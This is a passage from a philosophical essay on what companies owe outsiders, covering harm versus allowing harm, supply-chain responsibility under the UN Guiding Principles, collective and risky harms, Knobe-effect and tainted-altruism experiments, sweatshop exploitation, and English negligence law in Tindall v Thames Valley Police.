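On all of these accounts, the works does harm with its discharge but only allows harm if it keeps its water. The accounts differ on patents largely because they differ on ownership. If a patent is a legal device for encouraging research, as most economists think, a government can limit it without taking anything the company had before the law existed. Someone who believes that inventors naturally own their ideas will think the factory is stealing, though perhaps with a good excuse.

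These disagreements affect whether Roche, by enforcing its patent, would harm Thandi, the woman in Johannesburg who could not afford its cancer drug. Roche might never have to go to court, because other manufacturers know it could win and so do not build the factory. Roche could then say it has done nothing to stop them, but the threat of a lawsuit still keeps them out, and Roche chose to apply for the patent.

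A company that admits that enforcing a patent does harm may still be able to justify enforcing it. Its best argument is that patents fund research that will save more people later. As with free doses of Roche's drug, that argument is weak where patients could not have paid anyway. Even if Rickless is right that the company would only be letting these patients die, a duty of rescue would usually require it not to enforce the patent. In rich countries, where patents protect most of the company's income, it matters more whether enforcement does harm or merely allows it. If it merely allows harm, the company's interest in recovering its costs might be enough to justify it, but if it does harm, the company needs good evidence that the research would not happen without patents.

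## Harm through suppliers, shared harm and risk

The chemical works damages the river through its own pipe, but much of the harm connected with business is less direct. A supplier causes it, thousands of companies and their customers cause it together, or a company only makes it more likely. In such cases a duty not to harm might require very little, because no single act of the company plainly injures anyone, or a great deal, because almost everything a company does contributes to somebody's injury.

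### Harm by business partners

Suppose the works pays a contractor to take its sludge to a licensed site, and the contractor dumps it in a quarry above a village instead. The villagers have no dealings with the works, and its managers did not want this and may not have known about it. The best-known guidance on such cases is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted. It applies to companies of every size but covers only harm to human rights, such as the right to safe drinking water.

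Under the principles, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any such harm it is involved in. It may *cause* the harm or *contribute* to it. Even if it does neither, the harm may be *directly linked* to its operations, products or services through a business partner. What the company should do depends partly on its *leverage*, meaning its power to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. The examples in the table come from a United Nations guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012).

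| The company's part | Example | What it should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its effluent is the main pollution in a community's drinking water | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| It contributes | It changes an order at the last minute but not the deadline or price, so the supplier breaks labour standards to deliver | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Yes, alone or with others |
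| The harm is directly linked to it | A supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to children who work at home | Use its leverage or try to gain some, and otherwise consider ending the relationship | No, though it may choose to provide one |

If the works paid its contractor a fair price, checked the licence and had no reason for suspicion, it is only linked to the dumping. If it paid too little to cover the fees at a licensed site, it probably contributed to the dumping. Omissions count as well, so a manager who deliberately avoided asking where the sludge went could hardly use her ignorance to avoid paying for the clean-up.

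A lot of money can depend on whether a company has contributed to a harm or is merely linked to it, but there is no sharp line between the two. If a clothing company learns that children work in its supply chain and places the same order next season, its behaviour has not changed, but it now knowingly pays for their work. It is hard to see why that should not count as contributing.

A company with too little leverage over a supplier should first try to gain some, for example by offering training or joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, but it must also consider how leaving would affect people's rights. If it can't get something essential anywhere else, it may stay for a while, though the worse the abuse, the sooner it needs to see a change. The supermarket chain in Bangladesh would therefore have to consider the workers who would lose their jobs, even if leaving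 would not itself harm them. It also could not make up for unsafe buildings by paying for a school. According to the United Nations guide, human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so a benefit in one area cannot cancel a violation in another.

### Influence as a source of duty

Deriving a duty to act on linked harm from a duty not to harm is odd, since by definition the company has not contributed to the linked harm. Wood (2012) argues in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* that the duty must come from the company's influence over its partner. Ruggie had rejected this idea in 2008, arguing that being able to do something does not mean that one ought to. Wood agrees that influence alone is not enough, since otherwise a prosperous Canadian company with no connection to Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could.

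Wood builds his argument on the duty of rescue. Because this duty can fall on anyone, even a stranger who happens to be there, it makes sense to limit it to emergencies and small sacrifices. But few companies have a prior connection with the people involved in any particular abuse, so he thinks it is fair to ask more of those that do, and in less extreme cases. On his account, a company must use its influence if the threat to someone's rights is substantial, the company has a morally significant connection with the victim or the wrongdoer, and it can make an appreciable difference at modest cost. The closer the connection and the graver the threat, the more it should be willing to spend.

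A company may be connected to a harm through its people or its products. An employer has more reason than a stranger to intervene if the police threaten one of its long-serving workers over his politics. A company that makes glue has more reason than other companies to do something about children who sniff it, though it has never dealt with them. But Wood thinks a Norwegian oil company in Nigeria need not protest when a court sentences a young woman to death by stoning in a part of the country where the company does no business. This seems too lenient by his own standards. If the head of the company could save her by telephoning a minister, a duty of rescue would require the call even without any prior connection.

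A company can have a responsibility to try to stop a harm even if it cannot stop it alone. Wood discusses a case in which customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Perhaps none of them could have stopped it alone, but each could have urged the others to help. Similarly, if ten companies each buy a tenth of a supplier's cloth, no single company may be able to stop the supplier from employing children, but each can ask the other nine to join it in demanding that the supplier stop.

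Critics object that arguments like Wood's turn a duty of restraint into a duty to protect. Ruggie shared Hsieh's worry about companies that govern without a democratic mandate, and feared that if companies took on protection, a small, poor state would have less reason to provide it. Wood answers that companies will not become substitute governments if their duties depend on a connection, and that a state keeps its own duties whatever companies do. But he accepts that he is defending a duty to protect, and thinks the same considerations even require companies to use their influence to increase the good others do.

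Someone who thinks firms' only duty is not to harm could still accept part of Wood's conclusion. A clothing company that keeps paying for children's work helps keep child labour profitable, so that duty may be enough to require it to change. But Wood also thinks that if a factory is polluting a town's water, other companies in the town should press it to stop, whether or not they do business with it. Those companies would be helping the town. So the critics are right that this is a duty to help, but that is a reason to reject it only for people who already deny that firms have such duties.

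Wood still asks much less of a company that could prevent a harm than of one that is causing it. He thinks a company must stop what it is doing if it cannot otherwise avoid harming people, even if that puts it out of business. But it has to use its influence over others to prevent harm only as long as the cost stays modest.

### Many small contributions

Some harms are not caused by any single person or group that a company could influence. Lichtenberg calls them the *New Harms*. People now contribute to harm by heating their homes, flying to conferences or buying a phone whose metals may have helped to pay for a war. Each of them does very little, usually without noticing, and the victims may live on another continent. In the traditional picture of harm, by contrast, one person's act is enough to injure someone nearby, as when a driver runs over a pedestrian. Lichtenberg distinguishes burning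 fuel, which does damage only because many people do it, from exploiting a worker, which is wrong each time it happens, however few people buy what she makes.

Lichtenberg thinks people accept negative duties more readily than positive ones partly because negative duties look easy. Most people can get through life without killing or robbing anyone. But someone who wanted to avoid all the New Harms would have to investigate almost everything she bought and give up many of her habits. This could dominate her life as much as a duty to relieve poverty could, so Lichtenberg concludes that negative duties can be as demanding as positive ones. She also thinks that if the burden on the person who has the duty matters for one kind of duty, it should matter for the other.

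This removes one reason for accepting only negative duties, but it does not show that negative and positive duties are equally strict, since a duty can be hard to fulfil and still be binding. Lichtenberg notes that having to pay $10,000 may reduce Emma's responsibility to help the homeless, but James's duty not to kill his uncle is no weaker if sparing him costs $10,000. She suspects that murder is a misleading example, because people do consider the burden of avoiding harm when they judge accidents and other unintended harms.

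A different reply is that one person's share of a New Harm makes no difference. Giving $100 to a good charity may noticeably help someone, but burning $100 less fuel seems to change nothing. Lichtenberg concedes that giving probably achieves more. But she points out that if many small contributions have a large effect, each should have at least a tiny one, and that people copy one another. She adds that it is unfair to burn fuel at a rate that would be disastrous if everyone did it, whether or not one's own use makes a difference.

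Suppose twenty factories on a river each discharge a tonne of salt a week, and the water is safe to drink only if the total is no more than ten tonnes. If any one factory stopped, the water would still be undrinkable, so each can say that its own tonne harms nobody, yet together they have spoiled the water. Lichtenberg suggests that people should do their fair share to avoid harm, which here would mean each factory cutting its discharge to half a tonne. But if ten factories refuse, their ten tonnes use up the whole allowance, and the water will be safe only if the other ten discharge nothing.

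Lichtenberg does not decide whether people must do more when others do less than their share. She thinks the answer should be the same for harming as for helping, and that it is better to avoid the problem by acting together. When San Francisco banned plastic bags in supermarkets, shoppers no longer had to find out which bags did the most damage or rely on their own willpower. Similarly, the factories willing to cut back have good reason to ask for a rule that binds all twenty.

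Lichtenberg writes mainly about individuals. A large company can pay people to find out where its materials come from, and its contribution to a shared harm may be big enough to measure.

### Heat losses from one company's fuel

Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin measured such contributions for fossil fuel producers in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025). They ran a simple climate model with and without each company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel. From the difference in global temperature, they calculated how much the emissions had changed the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then used past data on extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region had lost.

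"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" (2025) estimates that extreme heat due to emissions from 111 producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron, the investor-owned company with the highest emissions, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of this loss. Tropical regions, which have done least to cause global warming, suffered disproportionately.

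The upper figure for Chevron is more than four times the lower one, partly because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions causes or how much hot days slow growth. Even the lower figure is very large, though it leaves out damage from storms and rising seas. Like Greenstone and colleagues' estimates, it also leaves out what people gained from using the fuel.

The comparison also subtracts one company's emissions while holding everyone else's constant. If Chevron had left its oil in the ground, other producers would probably have sold more, so total emissions would have fallen by less than Chevron's own. But this doesn't excuse Chevron, just as having a colleague ready to replace him didn't excuse the torturer.

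### The producer and the user

Most of the carbon in a barrel of oil reaches the air when a customer burns it, so an oil company may say that its customers do the harm. Quinn gave this idea some support by suggesting that the stricter rule against doing harm might not apply when the harm is remote from what someone does and more directly traceable to other people's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reply in *The Paralysis Argument* with the case of an arms dealer. A dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and will go to a competitor if the dealer refuses to sell. They think the dealer should refuse because selling would actively involve him in the killings. They also quote Foot, who thought that having someone killed seems morally just the same as killing him.

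The dealer knows that his customer is a murderer, whereas most people who buy petrol only want to get to work. This makes an oil company less wicked than the dealer, but it does not shift the company's responsibility to drivers. Quinn's exception was for harm that results from someone else's wrongdoing, and a person who drives to work from a village without buses has probably done nothing wrong. The company also decides how much oil to produce and can estimate the effect of all its sales, while each driver controls only how much petrol she buys.

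The producer and the user can both be responsible. Two burglars can each be fully to blame for the same burglary, and Chevron and its customers can likewise both be blamed for the same tonne of carbon. But anyone dividing up the cost must not charge for that tonne twice. A fair division would also depend on what else the company had done. A company that spread doubt about global warming or lobbied against cleaner energy made it harder for its customers to choose anything else, and should pay more.

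### A right against risk

Hsieh left open how much risk a company may impose on other people. If people had a strict right against all risk, the company would have to close its works, because one of its lorries could hit a cyclist. It would not even be allowed to rescue the town by sending clean water, because the tanker could hit a cyclist too.

The problem is more pressing for companies than for individuals, because companies take the same small risks so often. Suppose that each trip by lorry has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. A driver who makes one trip can reasonably ignore this risk. But a haulage company that makes a million trips a year will kill one person a year on average, and has about a 63% chance of killing at least one in any given year.

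A sensible rule about risk has to consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. MacAskill and Mogensen show why it does not work to let people ignore any risk below a certain probability. Suppose that pressing a button brings a small benefit but has a chance just below the limit of killing someone. The rule would let people press it, but it would also let them press a button that had the same chance of killing a million people.

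The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of this kind for accidents, and Lichtenberg suggests it as a possible model for the New Harms. Under his test, people are liable only if precautions would have cost them less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a storage tank at the works has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bursting and doing £50m of damage to the houses below. The expected damage is £50,000 a year, so the works should pay for a stronger tank if it costs £20,000 a year, but not if it costs £200,000. The test is practical, but the same reasoning would let the works leave out a £6m filter. The company would save money by leaving the people in the houses to bear the risk.

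### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think risk raises an even more serious problem for anyone who believes harming is worse than failing to help. Most of what a person brings about is remote and unforeseeable. If she drives to the supermarket, she slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it changes the timing of events on about 700,000 days of people's lives, counting each person's day separately. If lorries from the works held up 2,000 drivers a day, they would pass that figure within a year.

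The new child will grow up to affect other people's lives, including when those people have children. Some people will die in car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will avoid crashes that would have killed them. Over time, an ordinary trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others, and nobody can tell which number will be larger.

Suppose we should expect an act to cause *n* deaths and prevent *n* others. If causing a death and preventing one have equal weight, they cancel out. But if the reason not to cause a death is *k* times as strong as the reason to prevent one, the balance is *n* − *kn*, which is negative whenever *k* is more than 1. If *k* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, the balance is −1,000, so the reasons against the act outweigh the reasons for it by as much as the reason to save 1,000 lives. No benefit to the local shops could make up for that.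 If the driver sits at home instead, people will still die in the distant future, but she will mostly be allowing their deaths, not causing them, so the extra weight does not apply. It seems to follow that she should do as little as possible with her life, and that nobody should ever have opened the works.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll will save someone's life, a high roll will kill someone, and whoever rolls gets $1. People who think harming is worse than failing to help should refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen see little difference between rolling the dice and driving to the supermarket.

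They think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that it shows a tension in the common view that people have a strict duty not to harm others but only a modest duty to help them. They respond by accepting a very demanding duty of beneficence focused on the distant future, which some acts may improve enough to outweigh all the unforeseeable harm. If they are right, people who start out thinking that firms owe outsiders only a duty not to harm them may end up asking firms for more help than most defenders of positive duties ask for.

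### Each person's risk beforehand

Unruh (2023) responds in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* by considering behaviour that does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand. A trip to the supermarket may lead to somebody's death in a hundred years, but it was as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it. If the special reason against doing harm does not apply to such behaviour, ordinary life is permissible after all.

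MacAskill and Mogensen had already discussed a similar reply, using a case adapted from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose on-board computer disables the brakes when someone is in the way and stopping would let a greater number of patients on board die. Anyone might turn out to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance could reduce everyone's risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still must not use it.

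One can agree about the ambulance and still think ordinary trips are permissible. The town knows in advance that the ambulance will run people over in a certain situation, and when that situation arises, a particular pedestrian is in great danger. On the trip to the supermarket, nobody can ever tell that the driver is endangering the person who will die. The enchanted dice are a harder case for Unruh's approach. If nobody knows whom they would kill or save, rolling them need not raise anyone's risk, but rolling them for a dollar still seems wrong. Perhaps this is because the roller knows the death would follow directly from her roll. But then how a death comes about matters, as well as how likely it was for each person.

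Driverless cars, which Woollard discussed in 2023, raise a related difficulty. Their designers decide how a car will behave long before anyone is in danger, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm may not apply to them as it does to a human driver.

Looking at each person's risk is useful for companies even if it does not fully answer the paralysis argument. The works' lorries have unforeseeable effects on future generations, but no particular person can complain of these. The lorries also make the roads more dangerous now. Most people on those roads depend on goods that come by lorry, and may well be better off with the lorries than without them. A family living beside the gates, with 500 lorries a day passing their door, probably is not, so the works owes them extra care, such as lower speeds or a different route.

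The people below the storage tank have an even better complaint, because the tank endangers them and they get nothing in return. The works may therefore have to buy a stronger tank, even if it costs £200,000 a year, unless those people agree to accept something else.

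## Credit for unintended benefits and blame for unintended harms

In a 1785 book, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, including inexperienced customers who wouldn't notice if he charged them more. Charging a fair price is his duty, but he does it because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper's conduct "is not enough to make us believe" he acted from duty, in the translation reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*. The shopkeeper acts rightly, but his act has no *moral worth*, Kant's term for the special value of doing something because it is one's duty. Velleman contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant thinks the second man's honesty has moral worth, which Velleman calls one of the most puzzling claims in Kant's book.

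Customers get the right change from both men. Similarly, if the managers of the chemical works buy a stronger storage tank only to lower their insurance premium, the people living below it are as safe as if the managers had been thinking of them. Those people had a claim to protection, and it would be odd for them to complain about the motive. As with donated medicines, the benefit may not last if the motive is selfish, but a law or a strict insurer can make a selfish manager reliable, perhaps more reliable than a kind one whom nobody checks.

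The managers of the works deserve even less credit for the £3m it brings to local shops than the shopkeeper does for his honesty. He at least does his duty, whereas the works has no duty to bring the shops customers, and its managers pay wages to get chemicals made. Smith's point that self-interest can serve other people gives us reason to welcome such effects, but not to thank anyone for them. It might then seem fair not to blame the managers for harm they did not aim at, since nobody at the works wants a dirty river either.

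### The chairman who didn't care

Most people do not treat unintended harms and unintended benefits alike. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment as expected. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman does not care at all about helping it.

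Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people to check whether the result was limited to companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad there, knowing that this will move the soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. In this version, 77% said he put them in danger intentionally, and 30% said he took them out of it intentionally. Across both experiments, people's ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

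Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large collaborative project. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two groups, compared with 1.45 in the original. It also lists a second successful replication. But a Persian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, used more varied stories with an Iranian sample and did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on the culture or on the story.

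Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why the effect occurs. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides explanations by whether they appeal to people's concept of intentional action. Knobe's does, because he thinks moral judgement helps determine when people apply the concept. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think the answers reflect how people use the word "intentionally" in conversation. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally would seem to excuse him, so people who want to blame him say he harmed it intentionally. In a reply, Knobe notes that Adams and Steadman accept his finding about ordinary language and question only what it reveals about the concept. *Explaining the Knobe effect* accepts that moral considerations play some role but questions whether they generally distort how people apply concepts.

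Knobe later gave Yale Scientific an explanation based on people's expectations. The two chairmen are equally indifferent to the environment, but people expect a decent person to be reluctant to harm it and keen to help it. Compared with such a person, the first chairman is far more willing to do harm and the second is far less willing to help.

The chairmen might deserve different treatment whatever "intentionally" means. The first ignored the environmental harm, which was a reason to stop the programme or change it. The environmental benefit gave the second another reason to do what he did anyway, though he did not act on it. People can be to blame for a harm because they knew about it and went ahead without adequate justification, but to earn credit for a benefit they usually have to act partly for the sake of those who receive it. Kant's shopkeeper fits this pattern, since being interested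 only in money would not excuse him for cheating. The managers of the works can therefore be to blame for the harm to the river without deserving thanks for the shops' £3m.

Knobe compared harming with helping, however, but not with failing to help. Testing that distinction would require a third case, in which a chairman declines to clean up someone else's pollution because there is no profit in it. If people blamed him as much as the chairman who harms the environment, they would be rejecting the idea that harming is worse than failing to help. Some of the blame may also be for the chairman's attitude. A chairman who regretted the harm but went ahead for the same profit would do just as much damage, so if people blamed him less, the difference would reflect his attitude.

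In these stories, one man makes the decision. Michael and Szigeti ran related experiments on groups in *The Group Knobe Effect*, and took the results as evidence that people intuitively hold groups responsible as well. That helps explain why people so readily blame a company as a whole. Whether a company really is a moral agent is a different question, and List and Pettit's voting puzzle is better evidence on it than a survey.

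### Charity that pays

The second chairman got little praise, but nobody suggested that he should have left the environment alone. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) found that people sometimes judge a selfish person who does some good more harshly than an equally selfish person who does none. They begin with Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305m for charities over nine years. The public was outraged to learn that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, and the company soon collapsed. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual fundraiser fell from $71m to $11m.

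In the first experiment, 162 people read about a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and rated his morality 4.75 out of 9 on average. Another group read that she worked at a coffee shop, and rated it 5.62. A third group read both stories, rated the two men about equally (5.11 and 5.33), and thought the work at the shelter did more good.

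A second experiment measured this dislike in dollars. Newman and Cain asked people to imagine that they ran a charity and had to choose between two fundraisers. One charged a flat $10,000, while the other, a for-profit firm, took more for itself but often raised more for the charity. On average, people would give up as much as about $173,000 of the charity's income to avoid hiring the for-profit firm. People who imagined running a corporation that was raising money from investors would give up only about $59,000.

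Newman and Cain think people compare the selfish volunteer with someone who helps out of kindness, but do not think to compare the man in the coffee shop with anyone better. They tested this with a businessman who wants more customers and spends millions either on charity or on advertising. People rated him slightly lower for giving to charity (5.70 against 6.34, a difference just short of statistical significance). When reminded that he could have spent the money the other way, people rated him higher for charity (6.53) than for advertising (5.49).

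The last experiment used a real company, the clothing retailer Gap, which had promised half the profits from certain products to the fight against AIDS and malaria. Newman and Cain gave 206 people different amounts of information and asked them to rate the company from 1 to 9. The liking score includes trust and willingness to buy.

| What people read | Morality | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about Gap | 5.86 | 5.74 |
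| The same, and that it gives away half the profits | 7.12 | 5.91 |
| The same, and that it keeps the other half | 5.93 | 5.16 |
| The same, and that it did not have to give anything | 6.91 | 5.83 |

Reading one sentence about Gap's own share removed nearly all the moral credit the company had gained from the donation. People then liked Gap less than they would have if they had never heard of the donation, but they did not think it less moral. The evidence that doing some good can seem *morally worse* than doing none therefore comes from the stories about individuals, and people no longer judge it worse when they see both options.

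*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) suggests an explanation for why people compare selfish helpers with kind ones. People reserve praise, trust and status for those who give something up to help others, so someone who seems to claim these rewards without giving anything up looks like a cheat. Hafenbrädl repeated the story about the volunteer with 798 people and got a similar result, 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. In added versions, the man tells the woman at the start that he is only there because he wants to date her, and the scores were nearly equal, at 5.07 and 5.09.

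He also described the owner of a beach resort who cares only about money but cleans up a nearby beach because his guests expect it. Among 601 people, the owner scored 6.53 if the company advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if it did not. He scored 7.15 when he renovated the kitchen and pool instead, which was not reliably different from his score for the unadvertised clean-up. In an earlier version, though, people preferred even the advertised clean-up to building a private road for guests, so people do not always judge a company more harshly when it does good for profit.

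If Hafenbrädl is right, the townspeople will not mind that wages from the works are spent in local shops, but they may well mind an advertisement that presents the £3m as a gift to the town. They would be right to object, because the advertisement claims credit that nobody has earned, even though it leaves the shopkeepers no worse off.

### Is profit made at other people's expense?

People may also distrust companies because they think that profit comes at society's expense. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies of this belief. According to *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, a blog post about an earlier working paper by the same researchers, people rated 40 large American companies for profitability and for value to society. The more profitable they thought a company was, the less valuable they tended to think it was. The correlation was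 −0.62 across companies and −0.67 across industries. Two-thirds of participants showed this pattern for companies, and 91% did for industries. The companies' actual profits had nearly the same relationship to their perceived value (−0.57), so the pattern was not simply due to mistakes about which companies made money.

The researchers also described invented organisations, such as one that sells donated blood plasma to hospitals and another that lends small sums to poor people at high interest. People thought these organisations less valuable when they were called for-profit corporations than when otherwise identical ones were called non-profit organisations. The Rotterdam School of Management's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (2018) describes another study, in which people imagined running a company. Most believed that worse business practices would increase its profits.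 They became less suspicious after being reminded that customers can choose between competing firms and tell one another about bad ones. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference, which suggests that they were already doing so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's stereotypes of profit-seeking firms are too negative. The experiment with the labels is good evidence for this, because the organisations did exactly the same things. The ratings of real companies are harder to interpret. Jarrett (2017), in *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias*, writes that experts' assessments show the opposite pattern, with more profitable companies behaving better. But a profitable company can more easily afford philanthropy, and some companies are profitable partly because they do not pay for the damage they do, as Greenstone and colleagues' figures on carbon suggest. The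 reminders also describe a protection that customers have and third parties often lack. A buyer who dislikes the works' chemicals can go to a competitor, but the people downstream buy nothing from the works, so they have no custom to withdraw. They have better reason than its customers to suspect that some of its profit comes at their expense.

### Better than nothing

These studies bear on a puzzle about deals that help poor or desperate people but on bad terms. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, sets out the *nonworseness claim*, which holds that exploiting someone cannot be morally worse than having nothing to do with them, as long as the deal benefits both sides, is voluntary and does not hurt third parties. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the claim but did not accept it.

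Suppose a clothing company could open a factory in a region where people earn $2 a day. It would pay $4, though it could pay $6 and still make a good profit. Hardly anyone will criticise the company if it never goes there, but if it opens the factory and doubles the workers' pay, people will call it a sweatshop. Price gouging raises the same puzzle. After a storm, a trader drives 300 miles to a town without electricity and sells generators for £1,200 that normally cost £600. He could have stayed at home without doing wrong, even though his customers would still have had no electricity.

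Defenders of sweatshops emphasize the workers' consent. Zwolinski, in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that workers who accept such jobs exercise their autonomy and show what they prefer, so governments and boycotters should not interfere. He also doubts that companies must improve conditions voluntarily, at least if the argument is that workers have a right to better ones. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, describes how defenders also point out that the workers may have no similar source of income, and conclude that any exploitation is consensual and benefits the workers.

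The people who marked down the volunteer at the shelter were in effect rejecting the nonworseness claim, since they ranked doing some good below doing none. They stopped doing so when they saw both options, so a defender of sweatshops could say that critics make the same mistake when they compare the company that pays $4 with a more generous one but not with the company that stayed away. Critics may also assume that if the trader makes £600 extra, somebody must have been made worse off. Both errors probably explain some of the hostility.

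The complaint about exploitation is not mainly about motive. If the trader charged £1,200 to give the extra money to his church, his customers would have much the same complaint, and if he charged £600 purely to build up his business, they would have none. *The Exploitation of Work* (2016) gives the standard account of exploitation as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability to benefit from it. This is not always wrong, since a dentist benefits from toothache, so critics have to explain what makes a particular case wrong. Two common answers are that the terms are unfair and that they show a lack of respect.

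The nonworseness claim also assumes that someone who may refuse to help at all may help as little as he likes. The philosopher Joe Horton gives an example that casts doubt on this. Two children are about to be crushed in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both of them, but he will lose his arms either way. He is permitted to stay out because the sacrifice is so great. But if he does go in, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though that is better for the children than saving neither. So someone who is permitted to do nothing isn't always permitted to do something that is better than nothing.

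Higher wages, unlike the second child, do cost money. But if the company was free to stay away because opening a factory is expensive and risky, that reason is much weaker once the factory is open and making a good profit. Kates argues that owners owe their workers a nonexploitative wage even though they were free never to hire them. Preiss (2015), in *Global Labor Justice and the Limits of Economic Analysis*, also challenges the claim, arguing that the economic case for sweatshops has to be weighed against several values that people bring to the question.

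Calling a wage wrong does not commit anyone to stopping people from paying it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow a wrong to do more good. A shopper could consistently think the company ought to pay its workers $6 and oppose a boycott that would return their pay to $2. She might also conclude that if paying $4 is wrong, staying away is less innocent than it seemed, which would move her towards the positive-duties view.

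The claim would not help justify the works selling its spare water to the town for £3m. It applies only where someone is free to refuse the deal, and the works is not free to refuse because it has a duty of rescue.

Workers and customers are not third parties, so the claim helps little in working out what firms owe to outsiders. It applies only to deals that do outsiders no harm, so a clothing factory that empties its dyes into a village's river cannot appeal to it, even if its workers are grateful. The objection from exploitation doesn't apply to incidental benefits to outsiders either, because they come with no terms attached. A factory does not take advantage of a baker when its workers buy his bread. A firm that benefits some outsiders and harms none is therefore no worse than one that stays away, whatever its motive, though it may still owe help to people in danger.

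### Experiments on doing, allowing and enabling

Disapproval can affect whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing, as well as whether they call a side effect intentional. In 2008 experiments by Cushman, Knobe and others, people were more likely to describe morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing. This makes some arguments circular. If someone describes a drug company's patent lawsuit as doing harm because he already disapproves of the company, he cannot then use that description to show that the lawsuit is wrong. This risk is smaller with the discharge, since anyone can trace the chemicals from the pipe to the town before judging the works.

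Kahneman and Tversky's framing experiment led critics to suspect that people are only reacting to losses, but the town has lost both its clean river and its clean wells. If people cared only about losses, they should hold the works as responsible for the wells as for the river, which few would. Like Kamm's reply about the driver, this argument depends on people's judgments, and a sceptic will ask what influences those judgments. A defender of the distinction therefore also needs reasons, such as Quinn's argument about whose body it is.

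Philosophers had usually tried to classify every case as either doing or allowing harm, but in a 2014 paper Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland found that people regarded some of the philosophers' own examples as enabling harm. People also treated enabling differently from both doing and allowing when deciding who should pay compensation. So if the works levelled an embankment and let in a flood, many people might think it owed the town something different from what it would owe for polluting the water itself or for standing by. This gives some support for treating enabling as a separate category, but it doesn't show that the category matters morally. Similarly, the anti-profit studies found that most people thought profitable industries were less valuable, but this didn't show that they were.

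Experiments are more useful for finding out when a judgement depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or the label "for-profit". The two £1m filters would make a good test. Researchers could ask people whether the works has a stronger duty to filter its own discharge than to filter the leak from the abandoned mine. They could describe the works as a company to some people and as a charity to others, and describe clean water as something the town would either gain or get back. If people said in every version that the works had a stronger duty to filter its own discharge, neither a dislike of profit nor the framing of losses would explain why.

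## What the law enforces

Judges have to classify real cases, including ones where people's intuitions differ, and later judges have to make sense of their decisions. If nobody could tell harming from failing to help, more than a century of rulings ought to show it. The rulings are weaker evidence about what firms owe morally, because a judge may believe in a duty and still decline to enforce it. Melkevik, in *Against Samaritan Laws*, quotes a 1970 British ruling that accepted there may be a moral duty to help a stranger in distress, but held that "it is not practical to make it a legal duty".

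### Black ice

Most of these rulings belong to *tort*, the law of civil wrongs. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, anyone who carelessly makes another person worse off may have to pay damages, but nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger. The leading recent judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024).

Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and his car rolled into a ditch. Kendall, a former road-gritter, saw the danger and waved at passing traffic to slow it down. The police arrived, put up a "slow" sign and swept away the debris. After Kendall left in an ambulance, they took down their sign and drove off without doing anything about the ice. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died.

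Tindall's widow sued the police and lost. The court called the officers' conduct "a serious dereliction of their public duty", and a disciplinary tribunal had found one guilty of gross misconduct and the other two of misconduct. But the police had not created the ice, and failing to protect people from it did not in itself entitle anyone to damages. The same principles apply to private parties, so English negligence law would not normally make the chemical works pay for leaving the town without water after a flood it did not cause.

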